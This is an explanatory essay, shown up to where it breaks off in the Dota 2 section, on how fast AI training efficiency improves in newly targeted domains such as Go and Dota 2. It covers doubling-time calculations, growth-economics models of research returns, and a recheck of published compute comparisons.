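# Early efficiency gains in newly targeted AI domains and whether they fade

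## The question and how efficiency is measured

Training efficiency is the inverse of the computation needed to train an AI system to a fixed level of performance. It rises when researchers reach the same performance with fewer arithmetic operations, for instance through a better network design or a learning procedure that needs fewer examples. Cheaper or faster chips do not raise it, because the number of operations stays the same. Estimates of its doubling time in image recognition, translation, games and language modelling range from weeks to more than a year. Some of the shortest come from newly targeted domains, meaning tasks that a well-resourced research group has only recently begun to work on directly.

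Hernandez and Brown (2020), in *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, found that the computation needed to match AlexNet, the 2012 image-recognition network that set off the modern wave of interest in neural networks, had halved about every 16 months over seven years. In the same table, their figures for the board game Go and the team video game Dota 2 implied halving every 4 months and every 25 days. Over a full year, those three rates would multiply efficiency by about 1.7, 8 and 25,000. The last number is not a forecast, and Hernandez and Brown marked the two game entries as a "different regime" because each covers a short period and mostly the work of one research group. The speed of those gains still needs explaining, and it matters whether the next new domain will start as fast and then slow down.

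### From a gain to a doubling time

If efficiency rises by a factor *G* over an elapsed time *T*, the doubling time is

$$D = \frac{T}{\log_2 G}$$

where the logarithm counts how many doublings the gain contains. For image recognition, *G* is 44 and log₂ 44 is about 5.5. According to OpenAI, where Hernandez and Brown did the work, the series runs from June 2012 to May 2019, or 84 months. Dividing gives a little over 15 months, close to the published 16.

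| Task | Systems compared | Gain | Period | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image recognition | AlexNet, EfficientNet | 44-fold | 7 years | 16 months |
| English–French translation | Seq2Seq, Transformer | 61-fold | 3 years | 6 months |
| Go | AlphaGo Zero, AlphaZero | 8-fold | 1 year | 4 months |
| Dota 2 | OpenAI Five, its "Rerun" | 5-fold | 2 months | 25 days |

To get the 44-fold figure, Hernandez and Brown took public code for a range of later networks, trained each from scratch with little tuning, and noted when it first matched their AlexNet's score on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. That score was 79.1% top-5 accuracy, meaning the right label was among the network's five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures. The computation in a run is the number of operations per picture, times the number of pictures in one pass through the collection, times the number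 of passes. AlexNet took 90 passes. EfficientNet, the 2019 network at the end of the series, took 4, at half the operations per picture. (Its developers supplied that figure.) Two of the later networks needed more computation than AlexNet to reach the same score, so the trend follows only the known network that needed the least computation at each date.

This kind of measurement is sensitive to choices that look minor. When Hernandez and Brown made the later networks' learning rate fall more smoothly during training, measured efficiency often rose two- to four-fold, with no meaningful change in final accuracy. AlexNet had reached 78.8% accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and if training had stopped there, the measured gain would have been 30-fold. The doubling time is less sensitive because it depends on the logarithm of the gain, so a 30-fold gain over the same seven years still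 gives a doubling time of about 17 months.

AlexNet's training length affects the result more when only part of the series is measured. Efficiency grew 4.3-fold up to GoogLeNet, Google's network of September 2014, doubling about every 13 months. From there to EfficientNet it doubled about every 17 months. This apparent mild slowdown after a quick start can be produced by some 28 unnecessary passes in AlexNet's training. With AlexNet stopped at 62 passes, the doubling time up to GoogLeNet is also 17 or 18 months.

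Short intervals are a worse problem, because any error in the elapsed time produces a proportional error in the doubling time. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives a recent example in which the language model GPT-5 came out about a month after its rival Grok 4, performed about as well, and used roughly a fifth of the training computation. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* converts that into an annual rate of 5¹², or about 244 million-fold, and doubts that it reflects genuine progress at all. The Dota figure also compares two systems a couple of months apart.

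The measure counts the final training run but not the experiments that led to it. It also starts only once some system has reached the target, so it misses whatever made the target reachable. Hernandez and Brown guess that a scaled-up DQN, a 2013 program that learned Atari video games, could easily have needed 1,000 or more times the computation of DeepMind's AlphaGo to play Go as well. They suspect that efficiency often improves faster before a capability first appears than afterwards. Measurable "early" gains are therefore the ones that come soon after the first success.

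### How the game-playing systems learn, and how to score them

The Go and Dota systems used reinforcement learning, in which a program called the agent takes actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts itself to make the actions that led to reward more likely. In self-play, the agent learns from games against copies of itself, so it needs no human games to imitate and its opponents improve as it does.

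AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for Go, chess and shogi (Japanese chess), shows the cycle. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes how the program starts from random play and is given only the rules. Its neural network takes a position and outputs a probability for each move and an estimate of the final result. Monte Carlo tree search uses both to simulate continuations, from which it derives revised move probabilities. AlphaZero picks moves for both sides this way until the game ends. Training then adjusts the network so that its outputs better match the search's probabilities and the actual result, and the next games use the updated network. DeepMind used most of the hardware to play games, with 5,000 chips generating them and 64 newer ones training the network.

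Dota 2 is longer and messier, with two teams of five that each can't see much of the map. Berner, Brockman and colleagues (2021) report in *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* that OpenAI's agent for the game, OpenAI Five, played against its latest version in 80% of its training games and against older versions in the rest.

With agents like these, researchers often track a different quantity, sample efficiency, which is the inverse of the number of environment steps an agent needs to reach a fixed score. A step is one action and the game's response to it. Dorner (2021), in *Measuring Progress in Deep Reinforcement Learning Sample Efficiency*, argues that sample efficiency is the figure to watch for practical uses, where real experience is expensive to collect; in a simulated game, researchers can easily generate more steps. An agent that learns more from each step by running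 a much larger network may need fewer steps but more computation to reach the same score.

Both measures need a fixed level of skill, and games offer no equivalent of 79.1% accuracy. Researchers use ratings instead, most often Elo, a scale on which the difference between two players predicts their expected score against each other. For a player *d* points ahead, that expected score is

$$E = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{-d/400}}$$

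with a draw counting as half a win. A lead of 100 points means an expected 64%, and 200 points means 76%. For Dota, Berner and colleagues used a similar scale named TrueSkill, on which a lead of about 8.3 points corresponds to winning 80% of games.

Ratings are relative to the pool of players that produced them, and equal gains in rating may not be equally hard to achieve. Silver and colleagues note that frequent draws compress the rating scale in top-level chess. Berner and colleagues suspect that OpenAI Five's rating rose quickly early in training partly because beating bad opponents consistently is easy to learn. So a rating curve that flattens during one training run is poor evidence that research in the domain is slowing. The better test is to measure how much computation successive systems need to reach the same rating.

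### Three clocks for a domain's age

Whether a domain is new depends on how its age is measured. The measure can be years since anyone first worked on the task, years since the current method arrived, or cumulative effort, meaning the researcher-years and experiments spent on the domain. Below, "maturity" means how far along a domain is, measured in years or, preferably, in cumulative effort.

Go shows how much a domain's age can depend on the starting date chosen. The first Go program dates from 1968. According to *Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), research on Go intensified after IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but programs stayed at amateur level for years. Monte Carlo tree search brought a strong improvement in 2006. Deep reinforcement learning, which trains neural networks by trial and reward, succeeded on Atari games in 2013, and DeepMind combined it with tree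 search in AlphaGo in 2015. When AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players, in March 2016, researchers had been working on computer Go for almost half a century but had been applying deep reinforcement learning to it for barely a year or two.

Cumulative effort is the most meaningful of the three and the hardest to interpret. Some of the earlier work on Go carried over, such as the tree search that AlphaZero still uses, but other work, such as hand-written knowledge about positions, did not. Any estimate of the domain's maturity in 2016 depends on whether a researcher counts the work that the new method discarded.

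Dota 2, a game from 2013, was new by every measure of age when OpenAI Five began training in 2018. Translation was an old problem, but the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, was a new method for it. Image recognition shows that a new method does not by itself guarantee doublings every few months. Its series also begins with a new method, in 2012, yet the doubling time over the first two years was 13 months or longer.

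### Four explanations and what they predict

The most familiar explanation for a slowdown is that researchers find the easiest improvements first, and later ones take more effort. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes this as "lower hanging fruit being picked first". On this view, each doubling of efficiency takes more research than the one before, so with a constant number of researchers the doubling time keeps lengthening. The slowdown should be gradual and track cumulative effort more closely than calendar time.

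A burst of effort can also produce fast early progress. People and computing power pour into a task that has become exciting, and progress is fast because so much work is going on, even though ideas are no easier to find than elsewhere. Progress should then slow when the inflow levels off, and speed up again if a second wave arrives. Plotted against effort instead of time, the early years would not stand out. The post *METR time horizons now 10x year* applies this reasoning to estimates by METR, an evaluation organisation, of how long a task (in human working time) current AI agents can complete. It predicts that the recent fast growth will ease once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable share of computing budgets, since that share cannot keep multiplying. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) raises a related possibility for language models, that much of the measured efficiency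 gain follows from growth in computing power and not from a steady supply of new ideas.

Another possible explanation is that the first run is wasteful. A team trying to do something for the first time has little reason to limit the compute it uses, so its successor can use much less just by not repeating the detours. Berner and colleagues write that the Dota rerun avoided the "tortuous route" of the original, whose training had continued through months of changes to the game and the network. OpenAI says more generally that a new capability typically takes a lot of compute at first, and that refined versions then need much less. If this explanation is right, the compute required should drop sharply between the first system and the second and then fall at an ordinary pace, so the third system would be a useful test.

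The same suspicion has come up with language models. *Catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, a blog post, estimates how fast the computation needed to match earlier models falls. A commenter objected that the high rates came from two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers had used more computing power to make up for poor efficiency. A recalculation without those models lowered one summary figure from 57-fold to 44-fold a year but left the median at 16-fold, and the commenter withdrew the claim. Wasteful predecessors may inflate such estimates, but those two models did not account for the high rates in this one.

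Finally, a new method from outside can restart progress in a domain of any age. Chess is the standard example. Silver and colleagues call it the most widely studied domain in the history of AI, and AlphaZero, designed for Go, overtook the leading chess program Stockfish after four hours of training on thousands of DeepMind's chips. If progress depends on new methods, it should be fast after a new technique arrives and slower until the next one, in old and new domains alike. The number of years since anyone first tried the task should predict very little.

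These accounts can all be true of the same domain, and neither a single pair of systems nor a long-run average can separate them. Hernandez and Brown calculated that Go would need only a further 3-fold efficiency gain over five years, and Dota 5-fold, for their overall rates to overtake image recognition's. For Go, that is one doubling about every three years, which is very slow compared with its first year, yet the long-run average would still look high. Detecting a fade requires measuring the later interval separately, ideally with some record of how much effort went into it.

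### What depends on the answer

Forecasters already use these numbers. Forethought includes the Go and Dota doubling times in its evidence on the pace of AI software progress, though it calls them rougher than the image-recognition figure and puts most weight on language models. It uses this evidence to ask what would happen if AI systems took over AI research while the amount of hardware stayed fixed. The answer depends heavily on the returns to research effort, *r*, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research input doubles once. In Forethought's model, progress accelerates if *r* is above 1 and slows if *r* is below 1, with each doubling taking longer than the last. An *r* estimated from a domain's first burst of gains could fall on the wrong side of 1, and gains from removing waste in a first run provide almost no evidence about *r*.

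Regulation also depends on the rate. Some proposals apply safety rules to any model trained with more than a set amount of computation, and *The Closing Window* (2026) points out that this threshold has to come down as training becomes more efficient. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) estimates that training efficiency improves 2- to 6-fold a year. Epoch AI's best guess is about 10-fold, with an 80% range from 2 to 50. *The Closing Window* cites estimates from 3- to 60-fold, which over three years would reduce the computation needed for the same capability 27-fold at the low end and 216,000-fold at the high end. The 60-fold estimate matches the headline figure of the catch-up post, which measures how quickly developers reproduce a capability that someone else has only just reached. If gains of that kind fade within a year or two, a regulator who compounds them over three years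 will set the threshold far too low.

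## Theory: why progress might start fast and slow down

The returns to research effort, *r*, come from an equation that growth economists use to link research effort to progress. In that equation, ideas can get harder to find at the same rate in two fields while progress slows in one and holds steady in the other, depending on what happens to effort in each.

### The Jones model

Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, set out to repair earlier theories such as Paul Romer's of 1990. In those, an economy's growth rate is proportional to the amount of research going on, so a growing research workforce should make growth accelerate. Industrialised countries employed more and more researchers during the twentieth century, yet their growth did not speed up to match. Jones's remedy was to let new ideas become harder to find as old ones accumulate. Epoch AI, in *Do the Returns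 to Software R&D Point Towards a Singularity?*, applies the resulting law to the efficiency of software, *A*, and research effort, *E*:

$$\frac{1}{A}\frac{dA}{dt} = \theta A^{-\beta}E^{\lambda}$$

The left side is the growth rate of efficiency, and θ is a constant that sets the overall speed. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0, the same team produces the same percentage gain every year. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency halves the growth rate that team can produce. The exponent λ describes how well research can be divided among people working at the same time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is lower, the speed-up is smaller because researchers duplicate or obstruct one another's work. Dividing λ by β gives *r*.

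Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2020), in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?*, applied this idea to data from industries, products and firms. Everywhere they looked, research effort had risen steeply and progress per researcher had fallen. In their best-known case, computer chips, keeping up the regular doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. A chart of density against time would show a steady climb but not the increase in research effort needed to sustain it.

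Estimates of *r* for software vary. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, uses a default of 1.25, while Epoch AI estimated about 0.83 for the chess engine Stockfish. The worked examples below use λ = 1 and β = 1.2, which match the chess estimate.

### Constant effort and growing effort

In a toy example from Forethought, the first doubling of efficiency takes 2 research papers, the second 6 and the third 18. A lone researcher who writes one paper a month needs 2 months, then 6, then 18. If the workforce doubles each time efficiency does, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months. If the workforce triples each time, every doubling takes 2 months, so progress doesn't slow even though ideas are getting harder to find at the same rate as in the other cases.

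The general result comes from multiplying both sides of the Jones equation by *A* to the power β and adding up over time:

$$A(t)^{\beta} = A(0)^{\beta} + \beta\theta\int_0^t E(s)^{\lambda}\,ds$$

With λ = 1, the integral is simply cumulative effort. If effort is constant, the integral grows in proportion to time, and once the starting efficiency *A*(0) has become negligible, *A* grows like *t* to the power 1/β. The growth rate *g* and doubling time *D* are then

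$$g = \frac{1}{\beta t}, \qquad D = \frac{\ln 2}{g} \approx 0.69\,\beta t$$

So the doubling time is proportional to the field's age. With β = 1.2, it is about 10 months at the end of year 1 and 100 months at the end of year 10. These figures assume that the pace at that moment continues. Because progress keeps slowing, the doubling that begins at the end of year 1 takes about 16 months.

The result doesn't depend on θ or team size. A larger team reaches a higher efficiency, but at any given age its doubling time is the same as a small team's. A high *r* doesn't prevent the fade either. *GATE* takes its *r* of 1.25 from earlier estimates and sets λ at 0.4, which implies a β of 0.32. At constant effort, that β gives a doubling time of under 3 months in year 1 and about 27 months in year 10. A lower β shortens the doubling time at every age, but it still grows tenfold between those years.

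Now let effort grow at a steady rate *n*. Efficiency can only grow at a constant rate if the right side of the Jones equation stays constant, which requires *A* to the power β to rise exactly as fast as *E* to the power λ. That means β*g* = λ*n*, or

$$g = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,n = r\,n$$

Efficiency growth settles at *r* times *n*, the growth rate of effort, and stays there as long as effort keeps growing at that rate. If effort rises 50% a year, *n* is ln 1.5, or about 0.41, and efficiency doubles roughly every two years.

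Real fields can follow either pattern or move from one to the other. The table gives the doubling time, in months, for four histories of effort. All four have the same β, so easy ideas run out equally fast in each.

| History of effort | Year 1 | Year 3 | Year 5 | Year 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starts at year 0, then constant | 10 | 30 | 50 | 100 |
| Starts at year 0, then grows 50% a year | 8 | 17 | 21 | 24 |
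| Has long been growing 50% a year | 25 | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Has long been growing 50% a year, levels off at year 3 | 25 | 25 | 45 | 94 |

In the second history, progress starts fast and settles to a steady pace after a few years, even though effort keeps growing. The fourth has no fast start, and its doubling time begins to lengthen by ten months a year as soon as effort stops growing in year 3. That slowdown happens only because hiring stopped, but someone who saw only the efficiency curve might conclude that the field had run out of easy ideas. A slowing curve is therefore weak evidence about easy gains unless someone has also recorded the effort.

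How much progress slows also depends on a field's starting efficiency. Suppose a new field inherits knowledge from neighbouring fields equivalent to five years of its own effort. At constant effort, its doubling time then rises from 60 months in year 1 to 150 months in year 10, a 2.5-fold slowdown. The slowdown is close to tenfold only if the field starts with almost no knowledge.

### Applying the model to Go and Dota

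With λ = 1, the solution above implies that cumulative research effort, including the equivalent of any inherited knowledge, must grow by a factor equal to the efficiency gain raised to the power β. If β = 1.2, the 44-fold gain in image recognition would require a 94-fold increase in cumulative effort over seven years. The 8-fold gain in Go would require a 12-fold increase in one year, and the 5-fold gain in Dota 2 would require a 7-fold increase in about two months.

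The Go figure is conceivable if the count starts when DeepMind began applying deep reinforcement learning to the game, but impossible if it includes half a century of computer Go. The Dota figure is hard to believe wherever the count starts, since OpenAI's team had worked for many months before the rerun. Either β was far lower at the beginning than the chess estimate, or much of the gain came from something the equation leaves out, such as avoiding the waste of the first run.

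The game results are not enough to estimate *r*, for reasons explained in *Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024). The law has three unknown parameters, so even without random noise an analyst needs efficiency measurements at four or more dates. The Go and Dota comparisons have only two each. A common shortcut is to divide the growth rate of efficiency by the growth rate of effort, but this works best when both have been growing exponentially for some time. If efficiency rises in a young field while effort stays constant, the growth rate of effort is zero and the ratio is infinite.

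The choice of what to count as effort can matter even more. For chess engines, the input could be the people working on leading engines or everyone in the world who researches game-playing programs. Erdil and colleagues warn that the difference is large when a field is new, because a narrow count starts from a low base and can grow far faster than a broad one. Suppose a project achieves an 8-fold gain, or three doublings, while its staff quadruples. The shortcut gives an *r* of 1.5. If the analyst instead counts a wider research community that grew by 20% over the same period, the shortcut gives an *r* of more than 11.

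Erdil and colleagues report that many candidate measures of effort do not fit the data significantly better than assuming that effort has no effect. This is a reason to doubt any precise value of *r*, including the one used in these examples.

### Research as a random search

The Jones equation assumes that ideas get harder to find but doesn't include a reason why. One explanation treats research as a series of random draws in which researchers keep the best result so far. Progress gets harder because a new idea counts only if it beats every earlier one.

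The chance of that follows from a simple symmetry. Among the first *n* draws, each is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one holds the record is 1/*n*. *A record-driven growth process* (2008) points out that this is true whatever the distribution of quality, since a record depends only on which draw is larger. Sabhapandit (2019), in *Extremes and Records*, uses the same fact as a baseline for judging whether, say, weather records are falling unusually often. The expected number of records in *n* draws is

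$$1 + \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{3} + \cdots + \frac{1}{n}$$

The expected number of records in the first 100 draws is about 5.2, including the first draw, which is always a record. The next 100 draws add about 0.7, as do the 200 after that and the 400 after those, because each doubling of the number of draws adds about the same number of records. A lab that tests ideas at a steady rate would therefore see a cluster of improvements early, then longer and longer gaps, even if the quality of its ideas and staff stayed the same.

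John Muth's *Search Theory and the Manufacturing Progress Function* (1986) applied this kind of reasoning to manufacturing. In the simplest case, a factory tries new ways of doing a job, each with a cost drawn uniformly at random between 0 and 1, and adopts any that is cheaper than its current one. If the current cost is *c*, the chance that a try succeeds is also *c*, and a success halves the cost on average. As the cost falls, successes therefore become rarer, though each still halves the cost on average. The expected cost after *t* tries is 1/(1 + *t*).

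Most technologies have parts that affect one another. *The Role of Design Complexity in Technology Improvement* (McNerney, Farmer and colleagues, 2009) extended the model to a design in which changing one part gives *d* parts new random costs, and the designer accepts the change only if their total cost falls. If each part already costs a tenth of the maximum possible, a lone part improves on one try in 10, but the total cost of three linked parts falls on only about one try in 220. If *A* is the inverse of cost and each unit of effort produces one try, the paper's result has the form of the Jones equation, with λ = 1 and β equal to *d* times a number for the difficulty of improving a single part. β is therefore higher, and easy gains run out sooner, when a design's parts are more tightly connected.

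McNerney and colleagues also find that when a few highly connected parts account for most of the cost in this model, costs stay flat for long periods and occasionally drop sharply. A plateau in such a technology may therefore last only until one bottleneck is improved.

How much each record adds depends on how common exceptional ideas are. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones, 2022) considers different distributions of ideas. If the distribution has a Pareto tail, in which extremely good ideas are rare but not vanishingly so, the growth rate of the best idea's quality equals the growth rate of the total number of draws divided by a measure of how thin the tail is. This measure corresponds to β, and growing effort again sustains progress indefinitely. If the tail is thinner, as in a bell curve, the growth rate declines towards zero even when effort grows exponentially. The conclusion that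 growing effort prevents a fade therefore depends on an assumption about undiscovered ideas that nobody can check directly.

Jones also describes how steady exponential growth can return in thin-tailed cases if researchers can evaluate enough combinations of existing ideas. New ideas are often such combinations, and the number of possible combinations rises from about a thousand with 10 ingredients to about a million with 20. This version requires the flow of valuable new ideas to keep rising, whereas in the Pareto version the flow is constant. Jones cites rising counts of patents and academic publications as support, but these counts are at best indirect evidence for a single AI task.

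Muth and his successors assume a fixed set of possibilities. *Modeling of technological performance trends using design theory* (2016) criticises these models for leaving out the exchange between science and technology. An older model, Evenson and Kislev's *A Stochastic Model of Applied Research* (1976), includes this exchange. In it, applied researchers search a given distribution, and basic research shifts that distribution. The productivity of applied research depends on the gap between current practice and what basic knowledge would allow.

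This is the theory behind the "new method" explanation. After 200 tries with an old technique, the next has about a 1 in 200 chance of being the best yet. If a new technique makes an ordinary attempt as good as the old record, the count effectively restarts at one, however old the field is. In Evenson and Kislev's model, when basic and applied research are steady, the long-run pace of progress depends only on basic knowledge, and the amount of applied research determines only how far practice lags behind. If many people rushed into a task, practice would therefore catch up quickly, and progress would then return to the pace of the underlying science.

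### Experience curves

Manufacturing data show a similar pattern. In 1936 Theodore Wright published a study of aircraft production costs, and the regularity now called Wright's law or the experience curve goes back to it. If *y* is the number of units produced so far, the cost of a unit is

$$c(y) \propto y^{-\alpha}$$

so that each doubling of cumulative production lowers the cost by the same percentage. McNerney and colleagues give 20% as a typical value, which makes the 200th aircraft 20% cheaper to build than the 100th.

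Cumulative work doubles quickly at first simply because the total is small. A team working at a steady pace doubles its first month of work by month 2, then doubles the total again by months 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64. Four of these six doublings fall in the first 16 months, and the other two take four years. If each doubling lowers the cost by 20%, the cost falls to 41% of its month 1 level by month 16 and to 26% by month 64. Progress nearly stops when the cost is plotted against calendar time, but the same data form a straight line when plotted against cumulative work with both axes logarithmic.

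Muth's theory is consistent with a fast start, even though it allows initial improvement to be slower than the later power law predicts. In McNerney and colleagues' version, the first doublings of effort yield less than later ones because the design starts with some efficiency already built in. But at a constant rate of work, progress per month is still fastest at the beginning. Muth's theory also accounts for costs that eventually stop falling, which neither a pure power law nor the Jones equation allows.

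Experience curves are only a loose analogy for AI research. Forethought notes that they are usually attributed to workers and organisations learning by doing, and that they track production, not research. The curves for transistors and solar panels have lasted for decades, but research spending on both also grew exponentially. Experience is also hard to tell apart from time when cumulative production grows exponentially, because a cost that follows an experience curve then falls exponentially over time too. Some researchers prefer to describe the same data as a steady trend in time. Only a change in the pace of work can separate the two accounts, which is one reason a newly targeted domain, where effort changes abruptly, is informative.

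### Christiano's argument from low investment

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave the best-known statement of the burst-of-effort view in written debates with Eliezer Yudkowsky in late 2021. Yudkowsky expected advanced AI to arrive through abrupt jumps and took AlphaGo as a precedent. Christiano replied that so much progress at Go was possible because "there was extremely little investment in playing better go". DeepMind then put far more engineering into AlphaGo than anyone had put into a Go program before, so it wasn't surprising that a prototype won.

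His general rule is that a giant jump would be surprising where many people have been making slow, steady progress, and that many people will usually be working on a problem that is worth a lot of money. Large jumps should therefore be common in neglected areas and rare in important ones, and they should become rarer as an area attracts investment. He thought deep learning was already going through this change, with each new trick worth about as much as a modest increase in model size.

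Christiano acknowledged that Go had been unusual. He first estimated that DeepMind's best system was about five years ahead of the earlier trend, then revised this to about ten after rechecking the ratings. Yudkowsky suspected that the measure, which converted ratings into handicap stones, had been chosen in hindsight to make the leap look smooth. Christiano replied that the trend line he used dated from 2014, before AlphaGo.

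Christiano's argument differs a little from one based purely on a burst of effort, because he also holds that large improvements take more work in areas that more people have already searched. In the terms of the Jones equation, he describes a field with little cumulative effort, where one well-funded project can multiply the total several times over. The burst of effort and the easy gains then come together, and the gains should fade once the total is too large for any single project to multiply it again.

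The rule's weak point is that the boundary of a "field" is unclear. Few people had worked on Go with deep reinforcement learning, but many had worked on Go, and many more on neural networks. Small companies sometimes succeed in markets where large ones have spent heavily, and a defender of the rule can always say afterwards that their approach was the neglected one. Christiano partly answered this objection by listing the facts that would change his mind about a given jump: how fast earlier progress had been, how many people had worked on the earlier and the new projects, and how directly each project had aimed at the measure in question. Published comparisons of AI systems seldom include this information.

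### Objections to the Jones model

Some of the sharpest criticism of this framework comes from people who have used it. Anson Ho, who co-wrote *Estimating Idea Production*, and Parker Whitfill wrote for Epoch AI that both the model and its data are less reliable than most people debating AI progress assume.

One of their objections is that the equation sets no limit on how much research can happen at once, so an infinite number of researchers would make infinite progress in five minutes. Real teams have to run experiments and wait for the results, and some discoveries depend on earlier ones. Jones wrote the model for whole economies, where researchers and productivity grow by a few per cent a year. Ho and Whitfill worry about applying it to a future in which AI systems do the research and inputs grow by orders of magnitude in a few years. A newly targeted domain has some of the same problem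 on a smaller scale, because if waiting for experiments is the bottleneck, a sudden tenfold increase in staff will speed up early progress by less than the equation implies. The economist Philip Trammell has proposed a variant in which the current quality of the software limits how much extra research can achieve, but this variant is harder to fit to data.

Counting researchers also leaves out the computing power they need for experiments. Using OpenAI's growth since November 2022, Ho and Whitfill treated research input as a mixture of staff and computing power, with about two-thirds of the weight on computing. Spending on computing had grown about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency for language models had improved roughly 3-fold a year. These numbers imply an *r* just under 1. If computing power stopped growing and only the research workforce expanded, the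 returns would fall to a third of that. In a new domain, a burst of effort can therefore consist largely of added hardware, and efficiency gains may fade when the computing budget levels off, even if the researchers stay.

Forethought also raises the possibility that each increase in hardware brings its own supply of easy gains, because some algorithms only work at a scale of computing that nobody could previously afford. A field with growing budgets could then keep progressing as fast as a new one, and anyone applying the Jones equation would credit its researchers with progress that more hardware had made possible.

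Ho and Whitfill also point to ideas that spill over from other fields. The Transformer relies on residual connections, which let information skip past layers of a network, and that technique draws heavily on computer vision research. Measuring effort by counting language papers leaves out such contributions, and counting staff at AI companies leaves out academic research. Since the wider research world probably grows more slowly than the leading companies, including it would lower the measured growth of effort and raise the estimate of *r*. Spillovers can also look like a fast start in a new domain. A team can apply ten years of other people's techniques one after another in its first months, and its own record of effort includes none of that earlier work.

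The last of their objections matters most for whether early gains fade. For most areas of AI, analysts have only an average rate of efficiency growth over several years, so Ho and Whitfill had to assume that progress was constant to estimate *r*. Estimates based on this assumption can't show whether progress was faster early on. Ho and Whitfill would prefer experiments, such as giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and measuring how many improvements each group finds.

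## First systems and their successors in Go, Dota and other games

The two estimates of rapid efficiency gains in games each come from a single pair of systems. The Go estimate compares AlphaGo Zero with AlphaZero, and the Dota 2 estimate compares OpenAI Five with its Rerun. The developers published enough detail to redo both calculations. Redoing them supports the gain in Dota, but the 25-day doubling time depends almost entirely on the start date chosen. The gain in Go is itself doubtful.

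### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero, which DeepMind announced in October 2017, was the first AlphaGo program to learn without any human games. Hernandez and Brown multiply two numbers to get the 8-fold gain between it and AlphaZero. AlphaZero's whole training run used 4.4 times less computation than AlphaGo Zero's, and it had caught up after 390,000 of its 700,000 training steps:

$$4.4 \times \frac{700{,}000}{390{,}000} \approx 7.9$$

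Spread over one year, this gives the 4-month doubling time.

The 4.4 figure comes from OpenAI's *AlexNet to AlphaGo Zero* (2018), a survey of the computation behind well-known AI systems. Its estimates are meant to be accurate within a factor of 2 or 3. If the ratio were off by a factor of two, the gain would be either 4-fold, with a doubling time of 6 months, or 16-fold, with a doubling time of 3 months.

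A bigger problem is that DeepMind trained AlphaGo Zero twice. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser et al., 2017) describes a 3-day run and then a 40-day run with a network twice as deep. AlphaZero's reported training time for Go also changed. The December 2017 preprint gave 34 hours, but a year later *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (Silver, Hubert et al.) gave 13 days. On a computer-Go mailing list, Hiroshi Yamashita pointed out that the number of training games had also risen, from 21 million to 140 million, and asked whether this was a typo.

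Most of the hardware generated games, so we can roughly estimate each run's compute by multiplying the number of games, the simulations per move and the depth of the network. The last column of the table shows this estimate, with the 3-day AlphaGo Zero run set to 1. It assumes that games were equally long in every run and that the 40-day run used as many simulations per move as the 3-day run.

| Training run | Length | Games | Simulations per move | Network depth (blocks) | Relative cost |
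|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, short | 3 days | 4.9 million | 1,600 | 20 | 1 |
| AlphaGo Zero, long | 40 days | 29 million | 1,600 | 40 | 12 |
| AlphaZero, 2017 account | 34 hours | 21 million | 800 | 20 | 2 |
| AlphaZero, 2018 account | 13 days | 140 million | 800 | 20 | 14 |

The only pairing that comes close to 4.4 is the long AlphaGo Zero run against AlphaZero as described in the 2017 preprint, which gives about 5.5. Other evidence also points to the long run. OpenAI put AlphaGo Zero at 300,000 times AlexNet's computation, which is roughly 1.5 × 10²³ operations. Epoch AI's *Tracking large scale AI models* counts it among the first two models above 10²³.

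But at step 390,000 AlphaZero had almost certainly reached the level of the short run, the 3-day AlphaGo Zero. Both accounts plot AlphaZero's progress in Go against that run, and Silver and colleagues state in a footnote to the preprint that they did not try to reproduce the longer training. The 8-fold figure therefore seems to be the computation used to train the stronger AlphaGo Zero divided by the computation AlphaZero needed to match the weaker one. By step 390,000, AlphaZero had used more computation than the short run, about 1.2 times as much on the 2017 figures and about 8 times as much on the 2018 figures.

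This is a rough count, and Hernandez and Brown may have had information that DeepMind never published. Still, a lack of compute savings would fit AlphaZero's purpose, which was mainly to be general. A Go position keeps its meaning when rotated or reflected, and AlphaGo Zero used this to get eight training examples from each position. AlphaZero did not, because chess and shogi lack the same symmetry. In the 2018 paper, Silver and colleagues report that AlphaZero won 61% of its games against the short-run AlphaGo Zero, a lead of about 78 Elo points, and take this as evidence that a general method can make up for the lost data.

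The dates don't match either. The one-year interval ends with the 2018 paper, but OpenAI had already published its estimate for AlphaZero in May 2018, so that estimate must be based on the earlier preprint. The preprint appeared less than two months after AlphaGo Zero. If the 8-fold gain were real and the interval ended with the preprint, efficiency would have doubled about every two weeks.

Go programs almost certainly came to need less computation to train in these years, but the 4-month figure is poor evidence of how fast efficiency was improving. After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero overtook the version of AlphaGo that beat Lee Sedol, which DeepMind had trained over several months. The open project KataGo later cut the computation needed for strong play about 50-fold. Hernandez and Brown lacked the information to quantify the first of these comparisons.

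### OpenAI Five and its Rerun

OpenAI began training OpenAI Five on 30 June 2018. By 13 April 2019, when it beat the world champions, it had used 770 ± 50 petaflop/s-days. (One petaflop/s-day is a million billion operations a second for a day.) On 18 May, OpenAI began training a second system, called Rerun, from scratch with the finished code, the final network design and the current version of the game. By 12 July, Rerun had used 150 ± 5 petaflop/s-days.

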